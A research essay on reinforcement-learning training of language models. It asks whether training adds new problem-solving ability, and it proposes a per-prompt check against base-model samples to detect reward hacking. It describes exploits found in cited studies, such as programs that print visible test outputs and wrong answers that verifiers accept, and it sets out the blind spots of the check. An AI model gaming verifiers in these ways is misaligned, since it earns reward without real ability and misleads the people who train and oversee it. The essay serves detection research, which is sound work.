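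Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain training lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts. The totals imply 38 losses, meaning cases that only the base model solved. Gains therefore outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas in Chen and colleagues' plain training run losses were four times as common as gains.

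Two details weaken this evidence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count includes 86 unsolved problems, but the benchmark scores imply about 53. Without that model, the result is still a substantial 173 of 452. The starting scores are also oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.5% in Chen and colleagues' test. A short token limit or strict answer format could explain this. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish and box answers.

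Cai and colleagues compare only the complete method with plain training, so their result does not show how much of the difference came from the teacher's solutions, the choice of problems, or the repeated rounds. A new success after such training could come from the teacher's worked example for that problem, from a method learned from another example, or from the reinforcement learning that followed.

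### What a training run needs to record

Tracing a success on a previously unsolved problem requires knowing which of these aids the run used and when. Most of the methods above build on GRPO, so settings that list only "GRPO" don't show which ones the run used.

| Aid | What to record |
|---|---|
| Penalties for failure | The advantages actually applied in all-fail groups, and how many such groups contributed to the update |
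| Partial credit | Each part of the reward separately, the rate of complete passes, and the step at which the reward changed |
| Hints or rewritten instructions | The exact prompt behind each rollout, and the success rate on the bare prompt |
| Teacher solutions or reference answers | Which problems had them, and success rates just before and after training on them |
| Replay | Which version of the model wrote each reused answer, and under which prompt |

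The log should also keep the first passing rollout on each bare prompt, with its step number. If the model passed before it received any aid on that problem, that aid cannot explain the first success, although aid on other problems might have contributed.

A success that follows a hint may not depend on the hint, as the run on bare prompts in the POPE study shows. Finding out what the hint contributed requires a second run with the same problems and number of rollouts, but without the hint.

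## Checking training reward against the base model, prompt by prompt

A training log shows when a prompt first earned a reward and what help it had received by then, but not whether the model could already solve it before the run. Finding that out requires sampling the base model many times on the same prompt. A *ceiling check* compares the reward during training with what the base model reaches in those attempts, on the theory that training cannot take the model much beyond that level.

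### The base model as a ceiling

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for such a limit. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and overtook them on the mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem ($k = 128$). Another trained model, Oat-Zero, was nearly 30% ahead of its base model at first but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

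Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but that the trained model can no longer solve some of them. They then compared six training algorithms by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256, which they treated as an upper bound. The gap was large for all six and varied little between them.

If the base model's pass@k were a hard upper bound, a reward above it could not come from better problem-solving, and the most likely explanation would be an exploit.

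### Counting only sound reasoning

One objection to the bound is that pass@k counts a right answer however the model reached it. Uniform guessing on an AIME problem has a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, so part of the base model's score at large $k$ may be luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, *CoT-pass@k*, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This measure counts a correct answer only if the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before the answer, is also sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and had a smaller language model judge each chain of thought several times.

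The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because it came out after the base model's training data cutoff. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model solves the problems within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

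The judge is the weak point of this evidence. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but it sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same chain of thought. At $k = 1{,}024$, a single wrongly accepted chain is enough to count a problem as solved. The evidence also conflicts with the hand check by Yue and colleagues. On problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the trained model had at least one sound derivation for 23 of 25 GSM8K problems and 4 of 6 AIME problems, slightly fewer than the base model in both cases, though these samples are tiny.

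Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $b$. If a share $s$ of the rollouts in a large group reason soundly and the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for sound reasoning}, \qquad -\frac{s\,(a-b)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for unsound reasoning}$$

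So on average GRPO reinforces sound reasoning, even though the verifier checks only the answer. But the average for unsound reasoning includes all such reasoning, most of which fails. A particular unsound method that reliably reaches the right answer still gets a positive advantage. The result also does not apply to all-fail groups, because their $\sigma$ is zero.

The researchers' own training run gives some evidence about prompts the base model fails to solve. They sampled the base model 64 times on each of about 17,000 training questions and called a question hard if all 64 answers failed. On the hard questions, the share of answers that were correct and the share of correct answers with sound reasoning both rose, but the first rose faster. Part of the new reward went to answers that the reasoning did not support.

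### Which crossovers hold up

Two pass@k curves can also cross by chance. Values at neighbouring $k$ come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish a crossover. Yang instead computed a confidence band for the whole difference between the two curves, and counted a crossover only if the band lay above zero at some small $k$ and below zero at a larger one.

Of nine public checkpoints that Yang re-tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this criterion, a 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues had also studied. Its band fell below zero only at $k = 114$ and above, by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

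The curves may cross even when a test fails to detect it. Yang calculated that a comparison with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one estimated for ProRL. Overlap with the training data and answers cut off at the token limit could also have distorted these comparisons. To deal with both, Yang ran another comparison on the 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

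| Trained model | Lead over base at $k=1$ | Lead over base at $k=128$ | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Yang also trained four GRPO models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sampled them up to 4,096 times on each of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around $k = 200$ and were still behind by 10 to 17 problems at $k = 4{,}096$. The confidence band confirmed the crossover for only one of them. A copy fine-tuned on worked solutions led the base model by 24 problems at $k = 4{,}096$.

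So crossovers do happen, but they are small and depend on the model. The base model's pass@k is better treated as a reference level than as a limit, because it increases with the number of samples. For a problem with a success rate of 0.001, it rises from 23% at $k = 256$ to 98% at $k = 4{,}096$. Trained models can also exceed it on individual problems, as they did on the star graphs. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues with 256 samples per problem, a model trained with DAPO solved every AIME 2025 problem that its base model solved, plus two more.

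### What an average hides

Training reward can stay far below the reference level while the model learns to cheat on the hardest prompts. Suppose the base model solves 900 of 1,000 training prompts at least once in 256 samples and never solves the other 100, so its mean pass@256 is 90%.

During training, the mean reward on the 900 prompts rises from 40% to 70%, and 40 of the 100 base-unsolved prompts go from zero to full reward. The overall mean is then $0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.04 = 67\%$, well below 90%. The 40 newly solved prompts add only four of those points, so the reward curve would look like ordinary progress.

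More generally, let $u$ be the share of base-unsolved prompts, $r_u$ the mean reward on them, and $r_s$ the mean reward on the rest. The mean reward exceeds the mean base pass@k only if

$$u\, r_u > (1-u)(1-r_s)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.27 and the left-hand side is at most 0.1. Even if all 100 unsolved prompts reached full reward, the mean would not pass 90% until the model also succeeded on 89% of its attempts at the others. A mean above the reference level proves that some base-unsolved prompts have improved, but they may also have improved when the mean is below it.

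When $k$ equals the number of samples, a prompt's estimated pass@k is 1 if any of the base model's samples passed and 0 if none did. Training reward cannot exceed 1, so the comparison can reveal something unexpected only on prompts where no sample passed.

### The check on a single prompt

This suggests looking at those prompts one at a time. No published study appears to have used this check to detect reward hacking. The procedure below is inferred from the results in this and earlier sections, and its error rates are unknown.

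The check starts before training, with sampling the base model on every training prompt, say 256 times each, and listing the prompts with no passes. The instructions, verifier, token limit and sampling settings should be the same as in training. To save compute, sampling can stop at a prompt's first pass, which takes 10 samples on average at a success rate of 0.1 and about 92 at a rate of 0.01. A random subset of prompts should still get all 256 samples, since measuring losses later requires complete counts.

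The training log should record the first success on each listed prompt, along with the step, the number of earlier rollouts on that prompt, and the number of successes in the group. The count of earlier rollouts has to include those in groups that dynamic sampling discarded. The log should also show whether any earlier group on the prompt produced a gradient. In plain GRPO with 0/1 rewards, none could have, because every rollout in those groups failed. With format rewards, partial credit or penalties for failure, rollouts on the prompt may have changed the model before the first success.

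The number of passes in that first successful group can indicate whether the success rate had already risen. After 256 failures, the highest plausible success rate is about 1.2%. At that rate, a group of 8 with at least one pass has two or more about 4% of the time, and four or more about once in 70,000. If four of the eight pass, the success rate almost certainly rose before the prompt had given any gradient. In plain GRPO, the prompt's own reward can't have caused that rise, so it must have come from updates on other prompts or from outside help.

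The check is to draw fresh samples on every listed prompt, either after training or at a checkpoint chosen in advance, and count the passes. Training rollouts are unsuitable because the model changed between them and because people notice a prompt precisely when it has had a lucky group.

### Testing the later count

The exact test that Chen and colleagues applied to base-unsolved problems also works here. It compares 0 passes in 256 base samples with $c$ passes in 256 later ones. If the success rate did not change, the $c$ passes could be anywhere among the 512 samples with equal probability. There are $\binom{512}{c}$ ways to place them, and $\binom{256}{c}$ of those put every pass in the later set. The probability of that happening by chance is

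$$P(c) = \binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is a one-sided form of Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions. The unknown success rate drops out of the formula, so nobody has to estimate it.

| Later passes $c$ in 256 | Probability under an unchanged rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 0.0009 |
| 13 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.00002 |

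One later pass is no evidence. Five would be fairly convincing for a single prompt chosen in advance, but with hundreds of prompts, a few such counts may occur by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of prompts. For the 265 problems that Chen and colleagues followed, the threshold becomes 0.00019, and a problem needs 13 passes to meet it. At most three of those problems could have met it at epoch 2, and at most one at epoch 20. With 1,000 prompts, each would need only 15 passes.

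The large jumps that matter most for detecting exploits clear any such threshold, and they need far fewer than 256 later samples. With $m$ later samples, the formula becomes $\binom{m}{c} / \binom{256+m}{c}$. Three passes in 8 later samples have a probability of about 0.00002, low enough for a list of 1,000 prompts. Two passes in 8 have a probability of 0.0008, which is too high. Eight samples per prompt are therefore enough to find the large jumps, and the larger number is needed only for prompts where a small rise matters.

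A second batch of 8 samples per prompt from the base model serves as a control. If this batch also produces three passes on several of the listed prompts, something is wrong with the comparison, such as a difference in settings between the two base batches.

### Telling the explanations apart

The test shows only that a success rate has changed. Finding out why takes other measurements. Checking for exploits first makes sense because it usually takes the least work. One can run the passing answers through a stricter verifier or read some of them.

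A second check on the same rollouts can show a much smaller gain than the reward model does. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents that operate a computer and graded every training rollout with both a reward model and a rule-based check. With a reward model called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose 30.1 points by the reward model's grades but only 5.1 by the rule-based check. With the study's own reward model, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points, respectively.

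*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of reference judges to re-grade answers to medical and scientific questions, focusing on the grading criteria that the training verifier had begun to accept as met. The panel rejected some of these criteria throughout training, even with a strong verifier that agreed with it 92% of the time. With a weaker verifier, performance on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.

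Both studies measured averages, which may hardly change if exploits occur only on the newly successful prompts. A check on single prompts should therefore use the stricter verifier to grade those prompts separately. The verifier should also grade the base model's passing answers, because a strict verifier can reject good solutions too. A memorized answer will pass most verifiers, so for mathematics problems it helps to change the numbers and test again.

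Drawing more samples from the base model helps to identify rare successes. Yang points out that 256 samples cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, although 4,096 samples would give a 98% chance of at least one pass at the first rate and only a 4% chance at the second. If the base model still has no pass after 8,192 samples, its success rate is probably below 0.037%. At that rate, the chance of a success within 40 training rollouts would be at most 1.5%.

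Transfer should show up on unseen problems of the same kind. The cleanest test is to hold out a random part of the base-unsolved prompts before training. These prompts never contribute a gradient, so if their success rate jumps by a similar amount, the gain must have come from training on other prompts. If only the trained prompts improve, the likelier explanations are memorization or a rare success that was then reinforced. The model may also have transferred an exploit, so the stricter verifier has to grade the held-out answers too.

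Drift tends to produce losses alongside gains. When Chen and colleagues tracked both, losses of problems with at least five passes outnumbered gains that met the same threshold by more than ten to one, so looking only at the gains would have been misleading. If there are as many losses as gains, a second run with a different random seed can show whether the same prompts improve again.

### An example with invented numbers

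All the numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a model on 2,000 programming problems with plain GRPO, using groups of 8 and about 160 rollouts per problem. It also sets aside 100 similar problems that the base model failed 256 times.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Training problems with no pass in 256 base samples | 300 |
| Mean base pass@256 | 85% |
| Mean reward at the end of training | 62% |
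| Of the 300, problems with at least 3 passes in 8 fresh samples | 60 |
| Of those 60, problems where hidden tests reject every passing program | 48 |
| Of the 100 problems set aside, those with at least 3 passes in 8 | 18 |
| Of those 18, problems where hidden tests reject every passing program | 15 |

The pass rate has jumped on 60 of the 300 problems the base model did not solve, even though the mean reward is 23 points below the reference level and gives no cause for concern. For each of the 60, the probability of such a jump if the pass rate had not changed is about 0.00002 or less. On 48 of them, the programs that pass the visible tests fail the hidden ones. The team reads a few of these programs and finds that they print the visible tests' expected outputs.

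The log shows that on 45 of the 48 problems, the first group with any passing rollouts had at least four, and no earlier group on the same problem had given a gradient. The model had evidently learned the exploit on other problems. It uses the exploit about as often on held-out problems (15 of 100) as on training problems (48 of 300), which also suggests transfer.

The other 12 problems have programs that pass the hidden tests. The team samples the base model 8,192 more times on each, and the model solves 5 of the 12 once or twice. At a rate of 2 in 8,192, a problem has about a 4% chance of at least one pass in 160 rollouts, so a few such passes among the 300 problems on the list are not surprising.

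That leaves 7 problems, and the evidence on them is mixed. Three of the problems set aside also have honest new solutions, which suggests transfer. But the team re-tested 300 of the 1,700 problems that the base model could solve, and 4 had gone from at least 13 passes in 256 to none. Scaled to all 1,700, that is about 23 losses against 12 honest gains, which looks more like drift. The team would need a second run to tell whether it is transfer or drift.

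### Token limits, answer extraction and temperature

A base model can fail a problem for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty, and if the trained model later solves it, the success will look like a new ability. The most common cause of such failures is the token limit. Yang found that with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its answers to the same 1,000 problems, compared with only 12.2% for DeepScaleR. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the shares were 5.6% and 0.4%.

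The token limit also changed the conclusion. The two models' pass@k curves did not cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000, though not reliably, and Yang could confirm the crossover only at 32,000. A limit can also bias the comparison against the trained models. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models ran out of tokens more often than the base model and scored below it at every $k$ up to 64.

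When checking single prompts, it helps to test the base model at two response-length limits. The prompts it fails at the training limit are those where a reward would be unexpected. At a much longer limit, it will solve some of these prompts because it only needed room to finish its answer.

Answer extraction causes the same kind of error. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They interpret part of the gain from short training runs as better presentation of answers. Regrading the saved base samples with a lenient rule takes very little compute and removes prompts that are on the list only because of answer extraction.

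Sampling settings can make a solvable problem look impossible. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested their models at a temperature of 0.6, with a 95% cutoff that excluded the least likely tokens, whereas training runs often use a temperature of 1. Suppose a solution depends on one token that has a 1% probability at temperature 1, and a wrong token has the other 99%. At that temperature, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 samples includes the right token. At 0.6, the right token's probability falls to 0.05%, and the cutoff removes it. The base model would then fail every test sample, but training could produce a correct rollout in the first hundred without the model learning anything.

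### Blind spots

The check misses exploits that the base model already produces, because they raise the reference level. Suppose the base model can't solve a prompt honestly but exploits the verifier in 1 of every 1,000 samples on average. There is then a 23% chance that at least one of 256 samples passes, which keeps the prompt off the list. At 1 exploit per 100 samples, the chance is 92%.

The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues is an extreme case. They trained the small base model so that about 3% of its answers to each problem were wrong answers that the verifier accepted. With 256 samples per problem, practically every problem would have shown a pass, leaving almost none without a pass to monitor. Yet when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, training at one learning rate raised the wrong answers' share of the accepted probability by 60 percentage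 points, from a base level of about 13%.

Drawing more base samples makes this problem worse, because the extra samples include more exploits as well as more real solutions. Wu and colleagues warn that when many samples are drawn, even rare false acceptances can affect which problems count as solved. It is better to regrade the base model's passing answers with the stricter verifier and list every prompt that has no legitimate pass.

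The rejected answers show which exploits the model already uses. Li and colleagues recommend looking for accepted wrong answers that the model repeats across many prompts. In their experiment, two corrections to the verifier removed the same number of errors, but true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points depending on which errors they removed.

The check is useless for multiple-choice questions because random guessing can pass it. With five options, the chance that 256 random guesses all miss is about 1 in $10^{25}$, so every prompt counts as solved before training starts. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on law school admission questions learned to earn more reward with almost no change in test accuracy, and this check would not have detected that. AIME questions are less affected, but 256 uniform guesses still include the right answer 23% of the time.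 Shuffling the options and requiring the right choice in several orders makes guessing less effective. With five options and four shuffles, a random guesser has only a 0.16% chance of passing each try, but would still pass at least once in 256 tries about a third of the time.

The list also leaves out prompts that the base model solves without an exploit. In the Countdown-Code experiment, exploits replaced solutions that the fine-tuned models could already find, and the reward on those prompts would have looked normal. Any exploit found on the listed prompts is therefore worth searching for on all the others.

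### Related uses of base-model samples

Several studies sample a model before training to learn about reward hacking that occurs later. The closest to this check is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). It drew 16 programs per task from the base model and ran each against the original tests and a harder set. For each task, it recorded the share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the harder ones. It then trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the harder tests.

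According to Li and colleagues, that comparison suggests the base model had already produced the wrong programs that the trained model later wrote. If this is common, the first blind spot is serious. *Checking the Checkers* lists a result for leaky unit tests in which training reward rose by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20, so a large false gain in reward can occur without a visible loss of ability.

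Other work uses early samples for prediction. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often a model produces certain patterns before training and how often a language model judge wrongly accepts them, then uses both rates to predict which pattern the model will exploit. In two of its runs, the model later found a second loophole. Those loopholes had ranked second and third among the 13 remaining kinds on this measure. Deng and colleagues likewise start from the initial hacking rate, but their simulator also needs information about the training process.

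These methods look for exploits that the model already produces, while the check on single prompts looks for successes that the base model did not produce, so each could catch some exploits that the other misses. One could test the check on runs with planted loopholes, where a separate program records which solutions are honest, to measure how many of the jumps it finds are exploits and how many exploits it misses.
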